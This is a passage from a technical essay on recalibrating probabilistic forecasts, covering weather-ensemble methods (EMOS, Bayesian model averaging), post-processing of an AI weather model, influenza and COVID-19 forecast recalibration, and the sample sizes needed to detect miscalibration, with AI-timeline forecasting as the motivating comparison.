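When Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected the dates in *AI 2027*, they had only one stretch of history to measure the error against. Meteorologists, who also correct simulated futures, can fit a correction to thousands of past forecasts and test it on thousands more.

### Why raw ensembles are too narrow

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of physics to compute the next few days step by step. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, and small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasting centres run the model several times from slightly different starting states. Each run is a member of an ensemble, much like one trajectory in a simulation of AI progress.

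The members usually resemble one another too closely. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) point out in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* that errors also come from the model's physics, its numerical approximations and, in a regional model, the weather entering at the edges. Most ensembles vary only some of these sources, and only partly. An error that the members share shifts them all in the same direction. If it is the same every day, the ensemble has a bias, such as running two degrees too warm, but if it changes from day to day, the outcome often falls outside the ensemble's range.

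Raftery and colleagues measured the problem in a five-member ensemble that the University of Washington ran for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. If the five members and the outcome were all draws from one distribution, the outcome would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among them. It would then fall between the lowest and highest members four times out of six, or 66.7% of the time. In the 48-hour forecasts, it did so only 29% of the time for temperature and 54% of the time for air pressure.

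The ensemble's average still tended to have a larger error on days when the members disagreed more. The correlation between spread and error was 0.18 for temperature and 0.42 for pressure. A good correction therefore has to widen the forecasts while keeping them wider on days when the members disagree more.

Meteorologists usually diagnose these faults with a rank histogram. For each past forecast, they sort the ensemble members and find where the outcome falls among them. They then count how often the outcome lands in each of the *m* + 1 possible places, where *m* is the number of members. They read the histogram like a PIT histogram, and it is U-shaped when the ensemble is too narrow.

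A U-shaped histogram can mislead if it combines data from different places. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread everywhere but runs too warm at half the stations and too cold at the other half. The outcomes then pile up at both ends of the combined histogram, and widening every forecast would be the wrong correction. Separate histograms for each station would reveal the two biases.

### Ensemble model output statistics

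Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, correct bias and spread together. Their method, EMOS for short, replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution. If the members are interchangeable, the forecast for a temperature *Y* is

$$Y\sim N\left(a+b\,\bar{x},\; c+d\,S^2\right),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the members and *S*² their variance. The Washington members came from five identifiable sources, so the original version gives each one its own weight in place of the common *b*.

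The coefficients *a* and *b* correct the bias. The constant *c* is the variance that remains even when all the members give the same forecast, so it allows for errors they share. The coefficient *d* sets how much the variance increases with the members' spread. If spread was unrelated to the size of past errors, the fit sets *d* close to zero and gives every forecast nearly the same width.

To find the coefficients, a computer searches for the values that would have given the lowest average CRPS over a training window of recent forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

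$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where *y* is the outcome and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Gneiting and colleagues also tried minimising the logarithmic score, which is the same as the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood. Because that score punishes large misses much more heavily, the fit widened all the forecasts to guard against a few bad ones. Its 66.7% intervals for temperature contained 72.7% of outcomes, compared with 68.6% for the CRPS fit.

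### One temperature forecast, before and after

Suppose five members predict 21, 21.5, 22, 22.5 and 23 °C for tomorrow afternoon, and the fit to recent weeks gave *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1.6. The members' mean is 22 and their variance is 0.625. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.3 °C, and the corrected variance is 3 + 1.6 × 0.625 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2 °C. The next day the temperature reaches 19 °C.

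| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval | PIT value | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, as a normal distribution | 22.0 | 0.79 | 21.0 to 23.0 | below 0.001 | 2.55 |
| Only the mean corrected | 20.3 | 0.79 | 19.3 to 21.3 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Only the spread corrected | 22.0 | 2.00 | 19.4 to 24.6 | 0.07 | 1.99 |
| Both corrected | 20.3 | 2.00 | 17.7 to 22.9 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The raw forecast gave a temperature of 19 °C or lower a chance of less than one in 10,000. After both corrections, the chance was 26%. Had the temperature reached 22 °C instead, the raw forecast would have scored 0.18 and the corrected one 1.01, where lower is better. The correction can therefore worsen the score on any single day, but it only has to improve the average.

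The corrected forecast still depends on the ensemble's spread. If the members were at 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C, the mean would be the same but the corrected standard deviation would rise to 2.65 °C.

In the Washington data, Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the 40 most recent days and scored the forecasts on 39 later days:

| Forecast | Temperature: share inside 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS | Pressure: share inside 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS |
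|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 °C | 2.07 | 53.9% | 3.93 mb | 1.61 |
| Each member corrected for bias | 31.1% | 2.44 °C | 1.89 | 40.7% | 2.77 mb | 1.66 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 1.61 | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.39 |

Correcting only the bias of each member made the pressure forecasts worse. The correction pulled the members towards the average outcome and so closer together, narrowing an ensemble that was already too narrow. EMOS roughly doubled the width of the temperature intervals. It widened the pressure intervals much less on average, and in 28% of cases its pressure interval was narrower than the raw ensemble's range.

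A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but wind speed can't be negative. For wind, Baran and Lerch keep the same link to the ensemble's mean and variance but use a lognormal distribution or a normal distribution cut off at zero.

### Bayesian model averaging

The other method, from Raftery and colleagues, keeps the members separate. It corrects each forecast *f*ₖ for bias, centres a normal density *g*ₖ on the corrected value, and adds the densities together with weights *w*ₖ that sum to 1:

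$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k(y),\qquad g_k=N\left(a_k+b_kf_k,\;\sigma^2\right).$$

Each weight is the estimated probability that its member will give the best forecast. To estimate the weights, the computer starts with a guess. For each past case, it calculates the probability that each member was the best, given how close its forecast came to the outcome. It averages those probabilities across cases to get new weights, updates σ, and repeats until the values barely change.

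The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

variance = disagreement among the corrected members + σ²

The spread of a raw ensemble reflects only the disagreement among its members. It leaves out σ², the error variance that remains even if one knows which member is best. An ensemble can therefore be much too narrow even when its spread helps predict the size of the error.

A forecast for Packwood, Washington, for one evening in June 2000 shows how the two methods differ. Two ensemble members predicted about 11 °C and the other three between 17 and 19 °C. After correction, Bayesian model averaging gave the colder pair a combined weight of 0.46 and the warmer three 0.54, so the combined density had two peaks, near 12 and 18 °C. Its mean was about 15 °C, which no member predicted. EMOS always produces a single peak, and with similar weights it would have put that peak near 15 °C. The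 observed temperature was a little over 19 °C, above all five raw forecasts but inside the 90% interval from Bayesian model averaging.

One of the warmer members received a weight of only 0.03, although its past errors were the third smallest of the five. Its forecasts correlated at 0.95 or more with those of two other members, so it added almost no new information. The weights therefore don't rank the members by accuracy.

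When the members agree, the two methods give similar forecasts. They treat excess spread differently, since Bayesian model averaging always includes the full disagreement among the corrected members, whereas EMOS can shrink it. In a simulation where the raw ensemble was much too wide, 91% of outcomes fell inside a range that should have held 66.7%. Bayesian model averaging reduced the share to 72%, still a little too high.

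Neither method can add information that the ensemble lacks. In another simulation, Raftery and colleagues made the members unrelated to the outcome. The fitted *b*ₖ fell almost to zero, and the corrected forecast became the long-run distribution of the weather.

### A comparison on Hungarian forecasts

Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, tested both methods on 42-hour temperature forecasts from the Hungarian Meteorological Service's eleven-member ensemble. The forecasts covered ten cities from April 2012 to March 2013. The researchers fitted each day's coefficients to the previous 35 days, which left 323 days, or about 3,200 forecasts, for the test. If an eleven-member ensemble is well calibrated, its range should contain 10 outcomes in 12, or 83.3%.

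| Forecast | CRPS | Average error of the median | Share inside 83.3% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.228 | 1.57 °C | 60.5% | 3.98 °C |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.082 | 1.51 °C | 83.0% | 5.14 °C |
| EMOS | 1.069 | 1.48 °C | 87.6% | 5.77 °C |

Both methods reduced the CRPS by 12 or 13%, and they differed by only about 1%. The medians improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from better spread. EMOS scored better, but its intervals were too wide. Baran and colleagues preferred Bayesian model averaging overall because its intervals were narrower and contained almost exactly the right share of outcomes.

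Bias mattered more in the forecast for Debrecen on 2 July 2012. All eleven members were warmer than the observed 33.3 °C, with a median of 35.8 °C. The median was 33.8 °C after EMOS and 33.4 °C after Bayesian model averaging.

Correction can make some estimates worse. For wind speed, one version of Bayesian model averaging improved the probabilities but made the single best estimates less accurate than the raw ensemble's. The median went from 0.09 metres per second too high on average to 0.19 too low. Baran and colleagues blamed an overly simple bias correction, a problem they could identify only because they had hundreds of outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

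Weather services have mostly chosen the simpler method, EMOS. *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, Hemri and colleagues, 2015) reports that EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable tested at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (Phipps, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) says that earlier studies found a negligible difference in performance and that EMOS needs far less computing.

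### The same correction on an AI weather model

By 2025, ECMWF was also running the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network that learns to predict the weather from past data instead of solving physical equations. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correction system designed for physical models would work on AIFS in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*. They used IMPROVER, which Australia's Bureau of Meteorology already ran every day, without changing its settings. They only converted the AIFS output to a grid that the software could read.

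IMPROVER processes forecasts in three steps, using neither of the 2005 methods. It first subtracts the average error of the past 30 days, separately for each location and each number of hours ahead. It then converts the forecast into probabilities, such as the chance that the temperature exceeds 20 °C. AIFS gives a single value, which would make every probability 0 or 1, so IMPROVER assigns intermediate values according to how far the forecast is from the threshold. Finally, it recalibrates these probabilities with a seven-bin reliability diagram built from the past 30 days.

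Trotta and colleagues checked about 16 weeks of forecasts from 2024 against observations from 569 Australian weather stations. Correction improved the AI model about as much as it improved ECMWF's two physical models, and in some cases a corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw forecast with a lead time at least a day shorter. Adding the AI model to a blend of the two physical models also improved the blend significantly, even where the AI model was not the most accurate of the three. The blend may need a correction of its own, because an average of calibrated forecasts is not necessarily calibrated.

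The test covered one autumn and part of one winter, so it can't show how the correction performs in summer. It suggests that a statistical correction needs no knowledge of how a model works, as long as the model's errors repeat. But all three models predicted the same atmosphere, so the test doesn't show that the correction would work if the thing being predicted changed. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals as outcomes arrive, is another way to correct AI weather models.

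Some bias remained, and it changed as the forecasts reached further ahead. Trotta and colleagues suggest that the delay in getting outcomes may be responsible. The error of a ten-day forecast isn't known until ten days have passed, so the newest error available for correcting a new one comes from a forecast made at least ten days earlier. In that time the season has moved on a little, and the weather pattern may have changed.

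### How much of the past to use

Every correction of this kind needs a training window. A short window follows changes quickly, but a few unusual days can distort the coefficients. A long window averages out the noise but includes errors that are no longer typical.

A simple model makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a forecaster estimates today's bias by averaging the errors of the past *n* days. The daily errors scatter independently with standard deviation *s*, and the true bias drifts by δ each day. The estimate then has an expected squared error of about

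$$\frac{s^2}{n}+\left(\frac{\delta n}{2}\right)^2,$$

where the first term is noise and the second comes from relying on old errors. The sum is smallest when

$$n=\left(\frac{2s^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With a scatter of 3 °C and a drift of 0.02 °C a day, the best window is 36 days, and the estimated bias is typically wrong by 0.6 °C. With a window of 10 or 100 days, it is wrong by about 1 °C. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to eight days, and even then the typical error rises to 1.3 °C.

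Researchers choose the length of the training window by trying many lengths. Gneiting and colleagues tested windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure forecasts. Errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until 45 and then grew slowly, probably because the model's biases changed with the season. Windows under 30 days also produced distributions that were too narrow. The team chose 40 days and reported their main pressure results on the same test days they had used to make that choice. This could make the method look better than it is, but probably not by much, because all lengths from 30 to 45 days did about equally well.

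Other studies chose rolling windows of similar length. Raftery and colleagues used 25 days for temperature, as did *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) after testing windows of 15 to 50 days. Baran and colleagues chose 35 days for temperature and 43 for wind. The rolling window is still among the most common approaches, according to *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), which trains a new neural network every day on the latest 40 days. This network had to be smaller than the one trained on a longer fixed archive, because a larger one might have fitted the noise.

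Forecasters can use such short windows because they pool data from many places. Thirty days in ten Hungarian cities give 300 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The Washington ensemble's forecasts covered 102 days and were checked against 56,489 temperature observations, so a 40-day window held about 22,000. These cases are not independent, but the original EMOS estimates only eight coefficients from them.

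### When the model changes

Forecasting centres keep improving their models, and each improvement can make the archive a poor guide to the new model's errors. Suppose the old model ran 2 °C too warm and an upgrade removes the bias. A correction based on the average error over the past 40 days still subtracts 2 °C on the first day, which makes the forecast 2 °C too cold. After 20 days, half of the window comes from the new model and the correction is still wrong by 1 °C. The correction is free of the old error after 40 days.

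Raftery and colleagues gave this as one reason for their short window, since the Washington ensemble changed significantly several times a year. An upgrade that improves the raw forecasts can also change which correction works best, as happened with the Hungarian ensemble between two studies by Baran and colleagues. In the earlier data, only 46% of temperatures fell within the ensemble's range, and the best version of Bayesian model averaging had no bias correction. In the newer data, about 60% fell within the range, but the ensemble had acquired a slight bias, and a version with bias correction did best.

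A longer archive would cover more kinds of weather, since the past 40 days of autumn contain no heatwaves. Meteorologists can build an archive that is both long and up to date by running the new model on past dates. They take the stored starting conditions for, say, every day of the past ten years, run the new model from each, and compare the results with the weather that followed. This gives about 3,650 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for every station before the new model issues its first real forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) credits Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen with introducing these reruns, called reforecasts, in 2006.

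*Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) describes reforecasts as the ideal solution because they can supply many years of cases, including extremes, from a single version of the model. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) notes that reforecasts need a lot of computing and storage, and proposes a less demanding method that calculates how a change in the model should alter the old coefficients. In the paper's tests, the method worked for forecasts up to four days ahead.

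A reforecast is a kind of hindcast, so it must not use information from after its start date. A physical model starts from conditions on the past date, although its designers may have tuned it on the weather that followed. The risk is greater with a neural network, because its errors will probably be smaller on dates in its training data than on new ones. Forecasters can also make hindcasts of AI trends, but they have far fewer past outcomes to check them against.

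### What the archive depends on

Forecasters can detect a faulty correction to a 48-hour weather forecast within weeks. They also have enough cases to compare several correction methods, as in Hungary, and to discover that one makes the forecasts worse.

Even so, the corrected rank histograms for pressure in the Washington study were not quite flat, although the 39 test days included many thousands of observations. Gneiting and colleagues had not expected flat histograms, because pressure tends to rise and fall together across the whole region and 39 days contain only a modest number of separate weather patterns.

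Most importantly, forecast errors recur. A model that smooths out a mountain valley will get the valley's temperature wrong again the next day, and each winter is more like earlier winters than like summer. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* notes that these methods usually assume something close to stationarity. Training on a short window of recent forecasts lets the correction adjust to slow changes. When the model itself changes, forecasters can rebuild the archive by running the new version on past dates, because the same physical laws govern past and future weather.

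A forecaster who predicted one AI milestone a year would need 40 years to collect as many outcomes as one weather station provides in 40 days.

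## Influenza forecasts: recalibrating a forecaster from its own record

EMOS corrects the mean and spread of a weather ensemble. Many forecasters don't issue an ensemble, and outsiders may not know how they arrive at their probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) corrected influenza forecasts using only the distributions each forecaster had issued and the outcomes that followed. The same procedure would work on the raw output of an AI simulation, if anyone had a long enough record of its forecasts.

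### Replacing F with G(F)

The method starts from a forecaster's past PIT values. Let *G*(*p*) be the share of them that are at or below *p*. For a calibrated forecaster, *G*(*p*) = *p*. For anyone else, *G* converts each stated probability into the frequency that went with it. If only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the forecaster's stated 95% quantile, then *G*(0.95) = 0.80, and a user should read the next stated 95% as 80%. Applying this to every probability in a new forecast *F* gives the recalibrated forecast

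$$F^*(y)=G(F(y)).$$

The proof that this works takes one line. Let *Z* = *F*(*Y*) be the original PIT value of an outcome *Y*. The new PIT value is *G*(*Z*), and if *G* is continuous and increasing,

$$P(G(Z)\le u)=P(Z\le G^{-1}(u))=G(G^{-1}(u))=u,$$

so the new PIT values are uniform. It makes no difference whether the original forecasts were biased, too narrow or lopsided.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate *G* from past forecasts, which weakens this guarantee. With ten past forecasts, the correction turns the lowest PIT value into 0.1, the next into 0.2 and so on up to 1, so the corrected values are evenly spaced whatever the original ones were. A flat histogram for those forecasts is therefore no evidence that the correction works. It has to work on new forecasts, and Rumack and colleagues stress that this requires the new PIT values to have the same distribution as the old ones.

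The correction also has limits that more data would not remove. It applies the same *G* to every forecast, so it ensures calibration only on average. It also can't put probability where the original forecast has none, so if no trajectory in an ensemble reaches a milestone in 2028, the recalibrated chance for 2028 is still zero.

### The gain in log score

Differentiating *G*(*F*(*y*)) gives the density of the recalibrated forecast:

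$$f^*(y)=g(F(y))\,f(y),$$

where *f* is the original density and *g* is the density of the PIT values. The correction raises the forecast density in regions where outcomes used to fall more often than the forecaster expected, and lowers it elsewhere.

The log score of an outcome therefore changes by log *f*\*(*y*) − log *f*(*y*) = log *g*(*Z*). Since *Z* itself has density *g*, the average change is

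$$\int_0^1 g(p)\log g(p)\,dp.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the PIT values are uniform and positive otherwise. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much recalibration would help from the PIT histogram alone.

The paper's abstract gives the gain as the entropy of the PIT distribution, which has the wrong sign. The entropy *H*(*g*) is *minus* the integral above, and for values between 0 and 1 it can never be positive. Taken literally, the abstract would mean that recalibration harms every miscalibrated forecaster. Rumack and colleagues correctly derive the gain as −*H*(*g*) in their main text. They use log *f*(*y*) as the score, so higher is better. With the logarithmic penalty, −log *f*(*y*), the gain is a reduction in the penalty.

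### An 80% interval that covers 60%

Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes over a long record, with 20% falling below the intervals and 20% above. Suppose also that the PIT values were spread evenly within each of these three zones.

| PIT value | Share if calibrated | Observed share | Density *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
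| Above 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The forecaster now predicts what percentage of doctor visits will be for flu-like illness. The forecast is a normal distribution with a median of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the stated 80% interval runs from 2.36 to 3.64. After recalibration, the chance of a value below 2.36 is 20% instead of 10%. Because *G*(0.05) = 0.10, the new 10% quantile is the original 5% quantile, 2.18. The new 80% interval runs from 2.18 to 3.82.

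If the outcome lands inside the original interval, the correction lowers the log score by 0.288, since log 0.75 = −0.288. If it lands outside, the score rises by log 2 = 0.693. The average gain is

$$0.4\times0.693-0.6\times0.288=0.105,$$

which means that the recalibrated forecast typically gives the outcome about 11% more density.

These results depend on the assumption that outcomes are spread evenly within each zone. If the forecaster's errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.76, the original intervals would still cover 60% of outcomes, but many of the misses would be far outside them. The correct interval would then be 2.02 to 3.98, and the one computed above would contain only 72% of outcomes. Full recalibration would gain 0.24, more than twice as much. A good correction therefore requires knowing how far out in the tails the outcomes fell, as well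 as whether the intervals contained them.

### Twenty-seven influenza forecasters

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight every year since 2013. Rumack and colleagues used 27 computer models from a group of its participants. For every week of nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, each model had forecast seven targets for the country and its ten health regions. Four were the percentage of outpatient visits for flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three were the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the height of the peak.

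These forecasts were hindcasts, produced all at once with the same algorithm for every season, so the record was as consistent as a set of weather reforecasts.

The models' errors still changed within each season. Some models predict too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while the epidemic is growing and too high while it is shrinking. Combining both periods in one histogram could make these errors look like too little spread, as with weather stations that have opposite biases. Rumack and colleagues therefore estimated *G* separately for each week of the year, using forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same date.

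They combined three estimates of *G*:

- **Non-parametric:** the observed shares of PIT values, joined by a smooth curve.
- **Parametric:** a beta distribution fitted to the PIT values. Two numbers determine its shape, which can be a U, a hump or a slope. It needs less data, but its density usually goes to zero or infinity at the ends, so it can be badly wrong in the tails.
- **Null:** no correction at all, which guards against fitting noise.

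To test the correction on one season, the researchers set that season aside. They corrected each of the other eight with *G* estimated from the remaining seven, and chose the mixture of the three versions that gave the best log scores. They then estimated *G* again from all eight and applied the mixture to the season they had set aside. No season influenced its own correction, but the correction for 2012–13 used seasons up to 2018–19, which a forecaster in 2012 could not have used. The test would therefore miss some of the harm from a slow drift in the errors.

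The mixture improved the average log score of almost every model for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The average gain across models was about as large as the gain from forecasting a week closer to the event. The corrected PIT values were close to uniform for all but two models, which were very similar to each other and performed worse than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over all values.

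Across the models, each improvement in calibration came with a nearly equal improvement in log score, as the formula predicts. Models that were already well calibrated therefore had the least to gain. Recalibrating a combined forecast from all 27 models improved it only about as much as forecasting two days later would. Combining the models and then recalibrating the result worked better than recalibrating each model before combining them.

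The correction was least reliable for the timing and height of the season, where about a quarter of the models did worse with it. Rumack and colleagues trace this to forecasts made late in the season. Once the peak has passed, a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct week, and its PIT value is near 0.5. Many such values make the model look underconfident, so the correction sharpens even the forecasts made before the peak's timing was known. The arrival date of an AI milestone is a similar target, and forecasts made shortly before or after the event could distort a correction for early forecasts in the same way.

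### Other ways to estimate G

Machine learning researchers call this correction quantile recalibration. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, estimated *G* by isotonic regression, which fits the same kind of never-falling curve that Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted to rain forecasts. The observed share of PIT values below *p* never falls as *p* rises, so isotonic regression barely changes it, and the result is close to the non-parametric version for influenza. The method extends Platt scaling, an older correction for yes-or-no predictions.

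Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight public datasets with between 194 and 8,192 examples. They measured error as the sum of squared differences between stated and observed frequencies. With a neural network, recalibration reduced this error on all eight datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. With a simpler linear model, the error fell on six datasets but rose slightly on the other two, from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083. The method guarantees calibration only with enough independent data from an unchanging source.

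Even with plenty of data, a single *G* can leave forecasts of extreme outcomes wrong. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the possible outcomes into regions, such as positive and negative electricity prices. They recalibrate the forecasts within each region, then rescale them so that the average probability they give each region matches how often outcomes fell there. This made forecasts of negative prices much better calibrated, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. More regions generally helped, but only if each one contained enough past outcomes.

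Rare events seldom provide that many. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, let the correction depend on the circumstances *x* of each forecast:

$$F^*(y\mid x)=G\big(F(y\mid x)\mid x\big).$$

If someone knew this *G* exactly, the corrected forecast would be the true distribution for every *x*, not just calibrated on average. Estimating a separate curve for every set of circumstances would take a huge amount of data, so Cucuzzella and colleagues restrict the curves to a family with a few adjustable parameters and use machine learning to estimate how those parameters vary with *x*. They applied the method to the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of how much a storm will strengthen or weaken in 24 hours. Restricting the curves makes the estimates steadier, but the shape of the tail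 then depends partly on the chosen family, and the few extreme storms on record are too few to test that choice well.

### How many outcomes a correction needs

Suppose a forecaster claims 80% coverage and the true figure is 60%. To detect this, an analyst counts how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. A common standard is a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a calibrated forecaster and an 80% chance of catching the miscalibrated one. With the normal approximation, the required number of independent outcomes is

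$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.8-0.6}\right)^2\approx 28.6,$$

or 29 in whole outcomes. The analyst would fault the forecaster if 19 or fewer of the 29 fell inside. The exact binomial probabilities are close to the targets, with a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the fault.

Smaller faults take far more data:

| True coverage of the 80% intervals | Independent outcomes needed |
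|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | 419 |

Twenty-nine outcomes are enough to detect miscalibration but not to measure it well. The standard error of the observed coverage would be 9 percentage points, so a forecaster with a true coverage of 60% could easily appear to have 45% or 75%. The correction would then be much too strong or much too weak. About six outcomes would fall in each tail, too few to estimate well how far out the misses tend to be.

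In a standard large-sample approximation, estimating a correction's *k* parameters from *N* independent outcomes lowers the log score of each new forecast by about *k*/(2*N*) on average, or 1/*N* for the two parameters of a beta distribution. A forecaster whose standard deviation is 10% too small, so that the 80% intervals cover about 76%, can gain at most about 0.01 from recalibration. With 100 independent outcomes, the loss from estimation cancels that gain, and with fewer, the forecaster would do better not to recalibrate.

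The influenza models seem to have needed surprisingly little data. On average, the parametric correction helped after two training seasons and the non-parametric one after four. Each season supplied 77 PIT values for a given week, from seven weeks and eleven locations, so these are roughly 150 and 300 values. They were not independent, though, because a severe season tends to surprise a model in every region for weeks. If each pair of outcomes in a season has correlation ρ, the formula for correlated measures used earlier for the *AI 2027* grades gives the number of independent outcomes that a season is worth:

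| Correlation within a season | Independent outcomes per season | Seasons needed for 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 15 |

These correlations are hypothetical, but they show that a large archive can contain the equivalent of far fewer independent outcomes. Adding regions hardly helps, since a season can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent outcomes. The early success is also an average over 27 models, many of them badly miscalibrated, so it doesn't show that two seasons are enough to correct any particular model.

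Overlapping forecast periods have a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster predicts the level of some AI capability five years ahead and makes a new forecast every year. If each year brings an independent surprise, a forecast's error is the sum of five surprises, and forecasts made a year apart share four of them. More generally, with a horizon of *h* years, errors *k* years apart have correlation 1 − *k*/*h*, and the number of independent errors available for estimating the average bias is about

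$$\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}(1-k/h)}=\frac{n}{h}.$$

Collecting the equivalent of 29 independent errors would therefore take about 145 annual forecasts. Checking coverage would take fewer forecasts, because hits and misses are somewhat less correlated than the errors, but it would still take many decades.

Economists forecasting recessions also have few events to learn from and forecasts that overlap. *Reaching the Tail* (2026) notes that US records rarely begin before the mid-1960s, that fewer than 15% of months fall in recessions, and that a six-month forecast is not independent of a one-month forecast of the same recession. In its experiments, the variety of the calibration data predicted whether intervals would have the right coverage, but the number of recession months did not, because months from the same recession mostly repeat the same information.

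### When the epidemic changes

A correction can also do harm when the forecaster's errors change. The correction worked out above, for 80% intervals that covered 60%, gains 0.105 per forecast as long as coverage stays at 60%. If the forecaster improves and the original intervals start to cover the full 80%, the correction changes the average score by

$$0.2\times0.693-0.8\times0.288=-0.092.$$

It now costs almost as much as it used to gain. The break-even point is a coverage of about 71%.

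The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of whether past performance predicts future performance when conditions keep changing. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into the forecasts that the CDC published. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of combining the teams' forecasts. An untrained ensemble took the median of all the forecasts, counting each team equally. A trained ensemble used only the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. Like PIT recalibration, the trained ensemble assumes that future errors will resemble recent ones.

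Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts made up to April 2021, when the trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. They then fixed their choices and followed the results from May 2021 to March 2022. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a set of quantiles. The trained ensembles still did better for deaths, but did much worse for weekly cases in each state. The trained median's average score was about 2,387 cases worse than the untrained median's, and for the trained mean the difference was about 2,005.

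The failures came around the turning points. In July 2021, one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and its scores were by far the best. The trained ensemble gave it more weight because of those scores, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks its scores were the worst of all. The same thing happened in the Omicron wave in January 2022, when another model predicted the rise and then overshot the peak.

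Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks, so a good model could predict when deaths would start to rise or fall. A few models did this consistently well, and training identified them.

Limiting the weight of any one model greatly improved the case forecasts. The best limits were around 20% or 30%, and the Hub adopted 30% in January 2022. Ray and colleagues chose these limits after seeing the results, so the improvement is probably overstated. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. This may be partly because many European teams covered only a few countries, so in some places the "top ten" contained very few forecasts.

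Other comparisons are more mixed. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, an ensemble weighted by past scores lost less accuracy than an unweighted one when the epidemic changed in December 2020, at least in forecasts four weeks ahead. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers influenza hospital admissions from 2022 to 2025. An ensemble trained on the previous six weeks beat the untrained median in the first two seasons, sometimes only slightly, but did worse in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes.

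Rumack and colleagues suggest two ways to recalibrate when there is no regular season. One is to train only on the most recent forecasts, as meteorologists do. They say this has worked for COVID-19, but when the trend turns suddenly, the recent forecasts come from the wrong phase. The other is to use past forecasts made in similar conditions, for example when cases were also rising. Ray and colleagues propose something similar for weighting models whose records cover several waves. But forecasters often can't tell that a wave has peaked until weeks afterwards, so they may not know which part of the record to use.

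## Online conformal prediction: keeping coverage when conditions change

Forecasters who can't tell which part of their record still applies can adjust their intervals after every outcome instead. Online conformal prediction widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. Over a long run, this keeps coverage near its target even if the forecaster's errors change unexpectedly.

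### Split conformal prediction

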